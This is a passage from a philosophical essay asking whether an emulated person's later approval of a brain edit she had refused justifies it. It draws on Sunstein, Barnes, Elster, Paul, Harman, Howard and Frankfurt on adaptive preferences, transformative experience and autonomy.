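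Sunstein recognizes that the test could go badly wrong, citing the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero has come to love Big Brother. He still thinks later approval is highly relevant to how well a person's life goes from the inside, and he points out that it limits what a policymaker can do. This seems right for edits too. If Ada hated her new life, the laboratory could hardly claim to have improved it, so her approval at least removes one strong objection.

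### Barnes on disbelieving people about their own lives

Doubting what people say about their own lives can also be unjust to them. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that this often happens to disabled people who say they value being disabled. Listeners assume that nobody could really be happy being disabled, and attribute the statement to adaptation. Barnes calls this "testimonial injustice", Miranda Fricker's term for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve.

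Barnes argues partly from history. People once thought it was common sense that being gay, or being a woman, made a life worse, and they were wrong about groups they had not listened to. She also argues that the appeal to adaptation could be used to dismiss too much. Anyone could tell a contented gay man that his contentment is only adaptation, and most of us can see that this reasoning is flawed.

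Edited emulations could easily receive the same treatment. People could use "You only say that because of the edit" to dismiss anything an emulation says, including that it is in pain or that its owners are cheating it. The board has no reason to doubt Ada about such things, and if it starts to, it is discounting her rather than judging the edit.

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, agrees with Barnes that a person's experience gives her real authority about whether she is happy and what she values. He thinks it gives her much less authority about how happy she would have been in some other condition. His example is Anita, who is deaf. She knows better than a hearing stranger whether she likes being deaf, but if she has never heard anything, she cannot know from experience whether she would have preferred hearing. Marsh adds that her word would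 count for much more if she had once been able to hear.

Ada is in that stronger position, because she has lived on both sides of the edit. But someone who goes deaf at forty can still miss music and judge the loss by her earlier standards. Matilda Carter, in *Minority Minds*, notes that Barnes explicitly limits her analysis to physical disabilities. That limit matters here because the edit weakened the attachment Ada would have used to judge what she lost.

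Marsh doubts Barnes's argument that appeals to adaptation explain away too much. Sceptics can reply that they appeal to adaptation only where they already have reason to think the condition is bad. Marsh thinks the historical argument has a similar weakness. He imagines hermits who don't want company and say they just live differently. Many people would disbelieve them, though it is hard to say on what grounds, and the hermits could also point to society's poor record in judging minorities. That record is a good reason for the board to listen to Ada carefully, but it doesn't show whether she is right.

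Marsh argues for trusting disabled people on the grounds that the processes by which they adapt are at work in everyone. If those processes discredit what disabled people say about their happiness, they also discredit what sceptics say about their own. This is a strong reply to casual disbelief, but it does not answer doubts about Ada. The reason for doubting her is an edit to her brain that the doubters have not had, so they can doubt her comparison without doubting their judgments of their own lives.

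Some of the evidence Marsh cites suggests when to believe people who say they are content. In one survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, 58% said they would not want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. Marsh uses the figure to show that disabled people's testimony is mixed. But it also makes those who say they are happy more credible, since adaptation evidently does not make everyone in that condition say so. Similarly, if a hundred people had the same edit and forty complained, the thanks of the other sixty would be better evidence than unanimous thanks from people whom the edit had left unable to complain.

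### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which made "adaptive preferences" a standard topic, starts from the fable of the fox who fails to reach some grapes and decides that they were sour anyway. Elster asked why we should judge a society's justice by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants depend on what the society has offered them. A planner who counts only satisfied wants can fence off the vineyard and record no loss, because the fox no longer wants grapes. People who have never had much may ask for little, and the same planner would conclude that this is all they need.

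Elster did not object to every desire that fits a person's circumstances. In what he called adaptive preference formation, a causal process that a person neither chooses nor notices changes her desires. He contrasted this with "character planning", in which a person deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The fox thinks less of what he cannot get, whereas someone who plans her character usually learns to think more highly of what she has. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. If someone lowers the vine, the fox will probably want grapes again, but a fox who had tasted both grapes and plums and preferred plums would still prefer them.

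Martha Nussbaum looks more at what a person has come to accept. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Indian women who had long regarded violence at home or poor nourishment as simply part of life. She lists central human capabilities, such as being able to have good health, love other people and plan one's own life. She considers a preference suspect if deprivation has led someone to settle for less than a decent minimum of these. Terlazzo classes this account as perfectionist, meaning that it relies on a view of what a good human life contains. Barnes objects that applying it to disability means assuming that disabled people are worse off, which is the point in dispute.

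Serene Khader tries to give the people concerned more of a say. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, and if the person formed it in conditions bad for flourishing and would probably give it up after thinking it over in better ones. An aid worker who suspects that a woman has such a preference must therefore talk to her and help to improve her situation, and may find that she keeps the preference.

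None of this justifies dismissing what whole groups say about their own lives. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that autonomy-based and well-being-based accounts would both rule out the blanket claim that adaptation has distorted disabled people's view of their lives. Begon (2018), in *Disability, rationality, and justice*, separates preferences that are a poor guide to someone's well-being from those that are a poor guide to what justice requires. A woman who is content with half a man's wage may be as happy as she says and still be owed more. Similarly, Ada could be right that her days are good but mistaken in concluding that the laboratory owes her nothing.

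Some adaptive preferences seem sensible. A runner whose knees give out may take up swimming and come to love it, and it would be silly to tell her she is wrong to love it. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by how the person herself appraises them. The swimmer can look at how she came to love swimming and be happy with it, whereas a man who says he never wanted the promotion he missed may find, if he is honest, that he was saving face.

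In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and bad for her from another. Her argument relies on the possibility of transformative experiences. For example, a girl who hopes to become an engineer may grow up in a place where women do not become engineers, and come to want only to run her household. Running it well may now be good for her, and pushing her into engineering could make her miserable. From the girl's earlier point of view, the preference is still a loss.

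This describes Ada rather well. She may be right that long working days suit who she is now, and the earlier Ada may also have been right that such a life would be bad for her. Terlazzo's view allows both to be right, so the edited Ada's contentment cannot show that the earlier Ada was mistaken. This leaves open which point of view should prevail.

### Is Ada a fox?

Ada differs from the fox in one important respect. He stopped wanting the grapes because he could not reach them, but Ada could reach her family before the edit and could still call home tonight. The laboratory changed her wishes directly, rather than taking away her evenings and waiting for her wishes to adjust.

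She also passes Elster's check for adaptation, since giving her more free evenings would not bring the old longing back. Elster held that if a person knows she is free to do something else, necessity has not shaped what she wants. But he allowed that some other disreputable process might have shaped it, and the edit seems to be one.

Yet the feature that bothered Elster about the fox is more extreme in Ada. Her desires changed behind her back, and through no activity of her own mind. The laboratory planned the change, whereas in character planning people shape their own desires. Ada would resemble the Stoic if she had decided that her work mattered more than her evenings and had asked for the edit herself, but she had said no.

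The other tests are not much better suited to Ada's case. Nussbaum's list includes the ability to love and to form attachments, which the edit weakened, at least towards three people. But Nussbaum also lets people choose not to use an ability they have, as a monk does when he fasts with food available. Whether Ada lacks the ability or is choosing not to use it depends on whether she could love her family as before if she tried, and she has no wish to try.

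Ada's new preference does not count as inappropriately adaptive on Khader's test, because she would probably keep it after any amount of reflection in the best of conditions. A cruder edit that left some buried longing for home might leave a preference that does count, because good conditions could bring the longing out. The test therefore has the strange result that a more thorough edit is more likely to pass. It is reasonable for the women Khader wrote about, whose capacity to want more had survived their deprivation, but an edit can remove that capacity. Bruckner's test has the same difficulty, because it is the edited Ada who appraises the preference.

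Ada's approval may also be partly sour grapes. She knows that restoring her saved state would erase everything since the edit. People often come to accept what they cannot undo, and she may think less of those evenings now partly because she cannot have them back as they were. That part of her gladness should change if her options do. Suppose the laboratory offered to strengthen the old attachment and leave her memories and concentration alone. If she hesitated, some of her earlier certainty was probably sour grapes. If she declined without regret, adaptation would be a poor explanation of her approval, and critics of the edit would have to object to how the laboratory changed her desires.

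### Arneson's pill

A drug that changes desires raises the same question even when a person's options are not limited. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined that he was married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will remove his current desires at no cost and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These new desires are easy to satisfy, so the pill will increase his total desire satisfaction over his lifetime. If welfare is only satisfied desire, it seems he should take the pill.

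Most people recoil, perhaps because they look down on television. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an essay by St. Jules, replaces television with a more respected pursuit. In this version, the pill makes Arneson want only to learn about the world. He abandons Sam and everyone else, lives modestly and reads science all day, and is happier than before. If the pill still seems bad for him, the reason cannot be snobbery about his new tastes. The essay adds that a similar change may well become possible for mind uploads. This Arneson closely resembles Ada, who also gave up her family for respectable work.

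John Rawls complained that a theory that recommends such a trade turns us into "bare persons", who would drop any loyalty if doing so promised more satisfaction overall. Some people may be like that, and St. Jules would let them take the pill. But St. Jules argues that for someone who wants to honour his existing attachments, the pill makes things worse, and new attitudes, however well satisfied, should not outweigh the old ones.

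One reply is that people often misjudge what is good for them, and we sometimes overrule a child who ignores how she will feel next year. St. Jules answers that the child is neglecting feelings that she has or will have. Arneson's new love of reading, by contrast, will exist only if he takes the pill, so if he refuses, he ignores no one's wishes.

Heathwood defends the opposite view, that changing her desires to fit the world is just as good for a person as changing the world to fit her desires. He is answering Dale Dorsey, who in *A Theory of Prudence* (2021) describes an Air Force pilot called Faith. She has long wanted to be an astronaut, and can either take the last tests or swallow a pill that will make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. He argues that her later liking for a pilot's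 life cannot count in favour of the pill, because she will have that liking only if she takes it. By the same reasoning, the laboratory could not cite Ada's pleasure in her work as a reason for the edit.

Heathwood changes the example so that Faith takes no pill, but would come to prefer staying a pilot if she merely thought about it a little longer. Dorsey's principle seems to make it a mistake for her to go on thinking, which is hard to believe. Heathwood also describes Steven, who lives in Fargo, North Dakota, and is too depressed to care about the weather. Either of two drugs would cure him completely, but one would also make him love the cold and the other would make him love the heat. Steven is going to stay in Fargo, so he should obviously take the drug that makes him love the cold, even though he will love it only because of the drug.

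Steven's case seems to show that a desire can contribute to someone's welfare even if a drug caused it. But his new desire didn't replace an old one, because he had no feelings about the weather. When Faith thinks for longer, she changes her mind through her own reflection. Heathwood sets aside long-held desires as a distraction from his question, which is about voluntary choices and what is prudent, but in Ada's case the long-held desire is most of what is at stake.

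Even if Heathwood is right, the laboratory needs more than his view to show that the edit benefited Ada. If a satisfied new desire is exactly as good as a satisfied old one, replacing one with the other gains nothing. A swap helps if the old desire was going unsatisfied. Suppose Ada's family had died and she spent every evening longing to call them. Weakening the longing might then spare her a great deal of pain, whatever else we thought of it. The real Ada had no such longing, so the edit's defenders would have to argue that she now has more satisfaction in total, or point to some good besides satisfied desire, such as the research itself.

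If Ada has more satisfaction after the edit, a theory that only adds up satisfaction will count the edit as a benefit. St. Jules rejects such theories in favour of "preference-affecting" views, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but neutral to create new preferences in order to satisfy them. On these views, Ada's new taste for long days does nothing to make up for the closeness she wanted and lost.

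This may have implausible consequences. A boy whose parents make him learn the piano may end up loving it, and it seems odd to say that this love gave them no reason, for his sake, to make him practise. A defender could answer that the boy already wanted to enjoy himself and be good at something, and that the piano satisfied those wishes. St. Jules considers a compromise in which new satisfactions can outweigh old attachments if the gain is large enough, but thinks it still imposes too much on the person.

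The answer for Ada could also change with time. On the versions that count whatever preferences she has at present, her current wish to stay as she is counts in full. The edit was then bad for her when the laboratory made it, because it went against her wishes at the time, but reversing it against her will could be bad for her now.

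## The view that a changed judge cannot vindicate the change

Critics of Ada's edit can agree that she enjoys the long days, remembers the old ones accurately and means what she says. They object that the edit changed the standard she judges by, so she was likely to approve of whatever it did to her life. If a school changes its examiners and its syllabus in the same summer and marks go up, parents cannot tell from the marks alone whether the new syllabus worked.

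### The contented vampires

L. A. Paul opens *Transformative Experience* (2014), the book that started the present debate, by asking whether you would become a vampire. In Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), the vampires are modern and drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You have a single chance to join them. You would gain immortality, speed and strength, but become an undead monster that lives on blood. All your friends and relatives have already joined, and they tell you it is "the best thing ever".

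Paul thinks such an experience would transform you in two ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* calls epistemic and personal. An experience transforms a person epistemically if it teaches her what something is like and she could not have learned this without it. The usual example is the philosopher Frank Jackson's Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learns something when she first sees red, however much she has read about colour. An experience transforms a person personally if it changes her core preferences, her goals or how she makes her way through the world. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably teaches people what it tastes like without changing their values. Having a first child, Paul's main example, is supposed to transform a person both epistemically and personally, and so is becoming a vampire.

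This makes your friends' enthusiasm less helpful than it looks. They cannot convey what their life is like to someone who has only human senses. They are also comparing the two lives by vampire preferences, which the bite gave them. If a bite makes everyone love being a vampire, your friends would be just as enthusiastic about a change that was a disaster by every standard they used to hold.

Their testimony still has some use. A vampire can tell you that she sleeps by day and has not been ill for ninety years, and you can weigh those facts. Her verdict that becoming a vampire was worth it is harder to use, because you do not share the preferences behind it. Philosophers and psychologists dispute how much such reports should count, and this is the main disagreement in *Arguing with the Vampire* (Bloom, 2019), an imaginary argument with a vampire.

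The board can believe Ada when she says that she works for nine hours without tiring and is slightly bored on the telephone. But her verdict that the exchange was good has the same weakness as the vampires' verdict, because the edit changed the preferences she based it on.

### Did the earlier Ada refuse in ignorance?

The laboratory might try to use Paul's argument against the earlier Ada, who had never lived the edited life when she refused it. *Transformative Experience* (Villiger 2024), a survey of the debate, sets out the reasoning. On Paul's picture, a rational person assigns a value to each possible outcome of an option, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Part of an outcome's value is what it would be like to live through it, and Paul thinks we assess this by imagining ourselves there. If we have never experienced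 anything like it, we cannot imagine it, so we lack a value needed for the calculation. If the outcome would also change our preferences, we do not know whether to use our current preferences or the ones we would acquire.

If this is right and Ada's refusal was not well founded, accepting would have been no better founded, and the laboratory could not give her the missing number. A competent adult still has the right to refuse when the question is hard.

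Many philosophers also doubt that transformation defeats rational choice. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, argues that we nearly always know something about what a new experience will be like. Raising a child draws on abilities people have already used, and other parents can describe it. Anyone can tell that it will be better than a slow death by torture, and a rough value is often enough for a decision. Chang also thinks that Paul overemphasizes how experiences feel. Her example is Mike May, who was blind for 43 years before an operation partly restored his sight. Even if he could not know what seeing would be like, he could expect to depend less on other people and to be closer to his wife and children. These benefits, she argues, matter more to the choice than what seeing feels like.

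The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a related reply by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa. They imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe the experience, and it seems reasonable to look. Paul answers that a person who looks because others enjoy it is not choosing based on what the experience is like, and that in the choices that matter most to us we want to set the value ourselves rather than take it from others. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

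If these critics are right about how well people can judge transformative choices, Ada's refusal was better founded and the laboratory's position is weaker. She had known absorbing afternoons of work before the edit and had presumably met people who neglected their families for their careers.

Chang thinks that standard theories of rational choice already have a rule for such decisions. You decide by your present preferences, after taking into account what you expect to prefer later. A man who dreads fatherhood may decide to risk it on learning that he might well be ecstatic. Someone else may be put off further by learning that she would probably be miserable and deceive herself about it. Suppose the laboratory had told Ada that she would certainly be glad of the edit, and she had refused, replying that this was exactly what worried her. She would already have taken her later gladness into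 account, so nobody would learn anything from it that she had not considered.

Chang allows an exception for an experience that consists only in using a capacity no human has ever had. Nobody could compare such an experience with anything familiar, and becoming a vampire may be like that. The exception hardly matters for people choosing careers or thinking about children, but it matters more for emulations, because an editor could in principle give a simulated brain an ability that evolution never produced, such as following ten conversations at once. An emulation considering that edit could consult only emulations that already had the ability, like the human among the vampires. The exception does not cover Ada's edit, because longer concentration and weaker family feeling are both familiar from ordinary life.

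Chang thinks the ideal witness to a new experience would be a doppelgänger who shares all your relevant characteristics. An edited copy of Ada would come very close to this. But Chang grants that having an experience may change how a witness sees it. The copy could tell Ada a great deal about what the edited life is like, but she would judge that life by her edited preferences.

### A score that rises from 2 to 9

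Paul and Healy (2018), in *Transformative treatments*, argue that experiments have the same problem as individual testimony. In their first example, psychologists randomly divide some students into two groups, ask them all what they think of vampires, and have a vampire bite one group. When the psychologists ask again later, the unbitten students have not changed their minds, but the bitten ones all say that their lives are richer and that they would never go back.

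The students may have wanted to be vampires all along, with the bite only revealing it, or the bite may have replaced their preferences with new ones. Nothing in their answers favours the second explanation. We choose it because we know what vampires do to people.

Paul and Healy contrast revealing a preference with replacing it. An enhancement raises a closely related question: whether the edit improved people's lives by a fixed standard or replaced the standard. Suppose a laboratory runs two hundred weary emulations who rate their lives at 2 out of 10. It edits half of them, chosen at random. Six months later the unedited emulations still rate their lives at 2, and the edited ones rate theirs at 9. The edit must have caused the rise, since nothing else differed between the groups. But the laboratory would get the same result whether the edit cured the weariness or left them just as weary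 and made them think weariness an excellent way to live.

| | Life before the edit | Life after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by the old standard | 2 | unknown |
| Rated by the new standard | unknown | 9 |

The survey fills only two of the four boxes, and both the lives and the standard may have changed from one to the other. If the edit left the standard alone, the new lives would also rate a 9 by the old standard. If the edit changed only the standard, they would still rate a 2 by the old one. If the lives got worse, they might rate a 1.

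The laboratory can learn a little more by asking the edited emulations how they now rate their former lives. If they have simply come to love weariness, they will give those lives a 9 as well, and the laboratory will know that their standard has changed. If they say 2, the laboratory still won't know whether it has, because an edit could make people love a new way of life without raising their opinion of the old one.

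The laboratory most needs to know how the new lives rate by the old standard, which the edited emulations no longer hold. They may still remember it. Ada can explain why she refused, so the board could ask her what her earlier self would have given her present life out of 10. If she says 2, her answer is evidence against the edit, even if she is glad of it.

In Paul and Healy's second example, researchers randomly assign students to an introductory economics course. Those who take it become more selfish than the rest, and many of them say that their earlier lives were full of irrational decisions. The course may have indoctrinated them, or it may have taught them to think clearly about what they had wanted all along. If the researchers first sort the students by how selfish they are, they can find out who changes most, but not whether the change is indoctrination or clearer thinking. The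 students' own accounts do not settle it either. A student who says the course opened her eyes may have been indoctrinated, and one who says it made him a different person may be embarrassed about his earlier foolishness.

Paul and Healy think a transformative treatment also undermines the comparison between the treated group and the control group. A control group is useful because it matches the treated group, and so shows what the treated people would have been like without the treatment. An experiment would be unreliable if an assistant swapped the subjects for other people. Paul and Healy argue that a treatment that replaces people's core preferences does something similar, because it creates a new population that the controls no longer match. Even an unedited copy of Ada would match her only up to the edit.

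This may overstate the force of Paul and Healy's criticism. The controls still show that the treatment changed what people say, which Paul and Healy accept. Their criticism defeats only the further inference that, because the treated people are satisfied, the treatment gave them what they wanted before they had it.

People also disagree about when a change is deep enough to count as replacement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, studies have found that people see moral character and personality as most central to who someone is, and see unwelcome changes as more drastic than welcome ones. A board member who dislikes Ada's edit is therefore more likely to say it replaced her, while one who likes it may say it brought out the scientist in her.

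We know that the edit weakened Ada's attachments only because that is part of the example, as the bite is. A real board would have her answers from before and after the edit, and the laboratory could claim that she had always longed to work and that family duty had held her back. Her refusal counts against that story, though people sometimes refuse what they secretly want. The board would learn more from how she chose to spend her free evenings before the edit.

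### Harman on being glad afterwards

Expecting to be glad you did something is often an excellent reason to do it. Harman (2009) begins *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with an evening when she could work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work. By "glad" she means that she will prefer what she did to the alternative, whatever her mood.

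She then applies the same reasoning to a harder choice. Two parents can give their deaf baby, Stevie, a cochlear implant, a surgical device that would let him understand speech. Deafness has shaped the characters and friendships of their deaf friends, who would not want to have been different. If the parents decide against the implant, they will love the deaf man Stevie becomes and be glad of their decision, so it seems they should decide against it. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can argue in the same way that she should conceive now, because she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. Harman thinks both arguments are bad, and asks how they differ from the argument about the paper.

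In some cases the fault is obvious. Harman imagines a drug that warps its user's perceptions, so that she makes choices that seriously harm her and is delighted with them at the time. Her delight is unreasonable, so nobody would take the drug because of it. Similarly, an explorer should not set out if she knows that the trip will give her misleading evidence of a great discovery, even though she will come home pleased. But Stevie's parents would understand their situation accurately, and it is reasonable to love a grown son as he is.

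Harman suggests that the reasoning depends on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should adopt a preference now if she reasonably expects that she will later have it, that it will be reasonable, and that she will not by then be in a worse "epistemic or evaluative position". That is, she must expect to be no worse at knowing the facts or at judging what is valuable.

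Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with better information, you will reasonably think a storm is 80% likely, you should think so today, because your later self is in effect an expert. The principle makes sense here because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about the storm does not change between today and tomorrow.

Harman argues that preferences have no such fixed target. What it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, which changes over time. When Stevie is thirty, his parents will love a particular deaf man, and this will make it reasonable for them not to wish him different. While he is a baby, they do not yet love that man, so they do not have this reason. Years later, the young mother may admit that nearly everything would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world that has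 her child in it. That preference would not have been reasonable before the child existed. Harman concludes that Reflection for Desires is false, because a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now.

Her treatment of Stevie is controversial because she assumes that being deaf is worse than hearing, which many deaf people deny. But to argue against the principle, she needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer leaving him deaf, and the example of the teenager avoids the dispute.

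Like the parents Harman discusses, Ada changed in whom she loves, although she lost an attachment and they gained one. It may be reasonable for someone only mildly fond of her family to prefer long days in the laboratory. It doesn't follow that this preference was reasonable for the earlier Ada, who loved her family dearly, or that the laboratory should have acted on it for her.

A defender of the edit may be unable to use Harman's principle, because its proviso may not be met. An edit that made Ada overconfident, or blind to evidence against the edit, would leave her in a worse epistemic position, and her later gladness would be like that of the woman on the drug. Our example rules this out by stipulating that her memory and reasoning are sound. But the proviso also covers her evaluative position, and by Mill's test she may be a worse judge of her marriage now that she cannot enjoy it as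 she did.

Losing an attachment does not always make someone a worse judge. A woman who falls out of love with a bully may see him clearly for the first time. But Ada's husband and daughters did nothing to deserve her cooling, and she learned nothing new about them, so her evaluative position seems to have got worse. If it did, the principle does not apply to her. The laboratory could argue that it did not, but this would not help it much, because Harman's objection to the principle would still stand.

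The same mistake can be used to justify editing others. Harman examines an argument made by some deaf adults, who are reasonably glad that nobody cured them, see nothing special about their own case, and conclude that nobody should cure deaf babies. The laboratory could similarly argue that Ada is reasonably glad she was edited, that its other researchers are much like her, and that it should therefore edit them all. But those researchers still have the attachments that Ada has lost, which give them a reason to refuse. Harman holds that we can value people as they are and still choose differently for others. The board could therefore wish Ada well in her new life, decline to change her back, and refuse permission for the next edit.

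Harman still thinks later gladness is usually a good reason, though not a conclusive one, for believing that an action is right. If she works on her paper, for example, things will go better, which explains both why she will be glad she did it and why she should do it. But she says gladness can be an unreliable sign of such a benefit if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for a particular person or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last condition seems to fit Ada, who finds it hard to see herself in the woman who arranged her work around a telephone call. It would not fit an emulation whose edit only relieved her tiredness after lunch. She would be glad to be less tired, which was good by the standards she had before the edit.

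### Glad either way

If the fourteen-year-old waits and has a different child, Tommy, in her twenties, she will be glad she waited, because otherwise Tommy would not exist. So she will be glad of her choice whether she waits or not. The reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it" would then support both having a baby now and waiting, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

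The same is true of Ada. If the laboratory had respected her refusal, she would be calling home this evening and would be glad that nobody had edited her brain. Each option produces a self who would approve of it. Her approval of the edit is therefore no reason to prefer it to leaving her alone, just as Mary's approval could not decide between Sunstein's two health plans.

Harman thinks a chooser who will be glad either way can still choose wrongly, though some people would deny this. On her view, the girl's life would go so much better if she waited that it would be unreasonable not to, even though she would come to love the baby. The self that an option produces may therefore approve of it even if it was unreasonable to choose.

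How glad each option would leave someone is a poor guide to which is wiser. Harman describes a woman with four children who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, and she knows she should not have one. But if she did, she would love the child so much that she could not bear to imagine the world without it, whereas if she does not, she will be only mildly glad of her good sense. Her gladness would be stronger if she had the child because love arouses more passion than prudence does. The comparison would be even less reliable for emulations, because the editor could increase the edited self's enthusiasm until it exceeded the unedited self's.

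### Comparing the possible futures

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks that Harman discounts too much later approval. Parents constantly make decisions that shape what their children will care about. If a child's later attitude doesn't count whenever it comes from a changed character, it cannot help to justify piano lessons. Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only the future in which the decision is made. On Howard's account, a decision on someone's behalf is justified if she would reasonably be glad of it and would also reasonably have regretted the alternative. Piano lessons meet this standard if the child will one day enjoy playing and would otherwise have wished that her parents had made her learn.

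Howard tests the idea on A. J. Liebling's story of an old French clown who explained on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown's gratitude does not persuade us that his father did right. Howard points out that the father closed off most of the other lives his son could have led, so the son's gladness may be an adaptive preference. The son would also have been glad if his legs had not been broken, and nobody would have had that reason to doubt his gladness, so the comparison favours leaving his legs alone.

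Howard does not share Harman's view that deafness is worse than hearing, and thinks Stevie would reasonably be glad either way, so his future attitudes cannot settle the question. That does not make the options equally good, and his parents must keep deliberating on other grounds.

On the reading most favourable to the laboratory, Ada's case is like Stevie's. She would reasonably be glad with or without the edit, so her approval doesn't settle whether it was acceptable. The board must then consider other evidence, starting with her refusal, which a baby could not have given. On a less favourable reading, her gladness after the edit is as suspect as the clown's, while her gladness without it would not have been, so the comparison counts against the edit. Neither reading justifies the edit. Howard is also writing mainly about parents, and the laboratory had no parent's authority over Ada.

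Other edits would pass. Suppose a fault in the scan has left an emulation with a constant ringing in his ears, and he is in no state to discuss it. If a technician removes the ringing, he will be glad, and if not, he will wish someone had. In either case he would be applying the standard he has always had.

Harman considers a rule much like Howard's but is unsure of it. Love can make it reasonable to be glad of a bad choice, and she suggests that some kind of aversion might similarly make it reasonable to regret a good one. She leaves open whether such aversions exist, but an editor might be able to create one. An edit could give someone such a horror of her former life that she would regret returning to it, and a rule that counts regrets would then favour keeping her as she is. Howard can reply that the regret must be reasonable, but the rule then relies on an independent way to tell which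 attitudes are reasonable.

John Rawls thought that no amount of later approval could justify the change in such cases. He imagined a psychiatrist who uses shock treatment to replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another, after which the patient sincerely endorses both the new belief and the treatment. Howard explains why this endorsement is an unsatisfying justification. The psychiatrist can say that he may give the treatment because the patient will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he will have given it to her.

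Yet Howard thinks that Rawls dismisses the patient's approval too quickly, since every value has some cause and we do not disown our values merely because they came from our parents or teachers. Her approval adds nothing to the psychiatrist's case if the treatment implanted the approval itself, but it may give that case some support if she developed new values over time and can defend them without mentioning the treatment.

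Ada falls between these two patients. The laboratory did not implant her approval, and she can defend her new life by pointing to her finished research, which other people also value. But when she ranks that research above her evenings at home, she relies on the same changed values that cast doubt on her later consent.

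## The view that approval counts only if it was formed in the right way

Every value has some cause, so critics who dismiss Ada's approval because of what caused it have to say which causes disqualify an attitude. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years under the heading of personal autonomy, or self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), they all treat brainwashing as a threat to autonomy but disagree about what makes it one. This is hard to settle because a brainwashed person still acts on her own judgement, and everyone's judgement depends a good deal on events outside their control.

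On structural accounts, the fault lies in the person's present mind, while on historical accounts it lies in how her mind came to be that way. In *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, McKenna (2012) compares the historical view with the way we classify burns. Two burns may look exactly alike, but only a burn caused by the sun is a sunburn. On a structural account, autonomy is more like weight, which we can measure without knowing how a person came to weigh that much.

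### Frankfurt's willing addict

Harry Frankfurt's structural account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Frankfurt's best-known examples are two drug addicts, whom Talbert (2009) discusses in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*. Both will take the drug however they feel about their craving. One hates the craving, which overpowers him, while the other is happy to have it and wants to act on it. Frankfurt thought that the second addict identifies with his craving and so makes it his own, which means he can be responsible for taking the drug even though he could not have stopped himself.

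The edited Ada resembles the willing addict, since she is pleased to want what she wants. Frankfurt also required a person's desires to fit reasonably well with the rest of her mind, which rules out some edits. Suppose the laboratory had given Ada a craving for work but left her love of home unchanged. She would sit at her desk every evening, unable to stop, wishing she could call her daughters. Frankfurt would not count the craving as hers, because it would not fit with the rest of her mind.

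The actual edit passes Frankfurt's test because it also weakened the attachment that would have made Ada object, so no part of her now resists the long days. To produce approval that satisfies the test, an editor only has to find and change every attitude that would lead her to object.

Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In a reply that McKenna quotes, he allows that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and says that she would be responsible for the choices that result from it. If she stands wholeheartedly behind a desire, he says, "it makes no difference" how she came to have it.

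Critics have often asked Frankfurt where the higher desires get their authority. If Ada's desire to work counts as her own only because a higher desire supports it, the higher desire needs support too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every level at once. But an edit can also produce decisive commitments. Gerald Dworkin, who held a similar view of autonomy, at first added a proviso to deal with this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, the proviso was that people are not autonomous if they identify with their motives only because others have decisively influenced them in certain ways. This rules out brainwashing, but it needs an account of which kinds of influence undermine autonomy.

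Talbert defends Frankfurt's conclusion without relying on higher desires. He argues that when we blame someone, we are responding to the ill will or indifference her action shows. If a woman knowingly hurts me because she thinks her amusement is a good enough reason, I can see what she thinks of me without knowing where she got her values. Talbert applies this to a woman whom brainwashers have turned into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injures someone, he thinks it is reasonable to blame her.

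This is a plausible view of responsibility. If the edited Ada stole a colleague's results, "the laboratory made me like this" would be a weak excuse. But her being responsible for her actions does not mean that her approval supports what the laboratory did. A man conscripted against his will may become a keen soldier who is responsible for what he does in battle, but his keenness does not show that conscripting him was right. Frankfurt and Talbert give the board good reasons to treat Ada as a full moral agent, whose promises bind her and whose present wishes deserve respect. They were not trying to show that a person's new character can justify the actions of whoever gave it to her.

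### Ann and Beth

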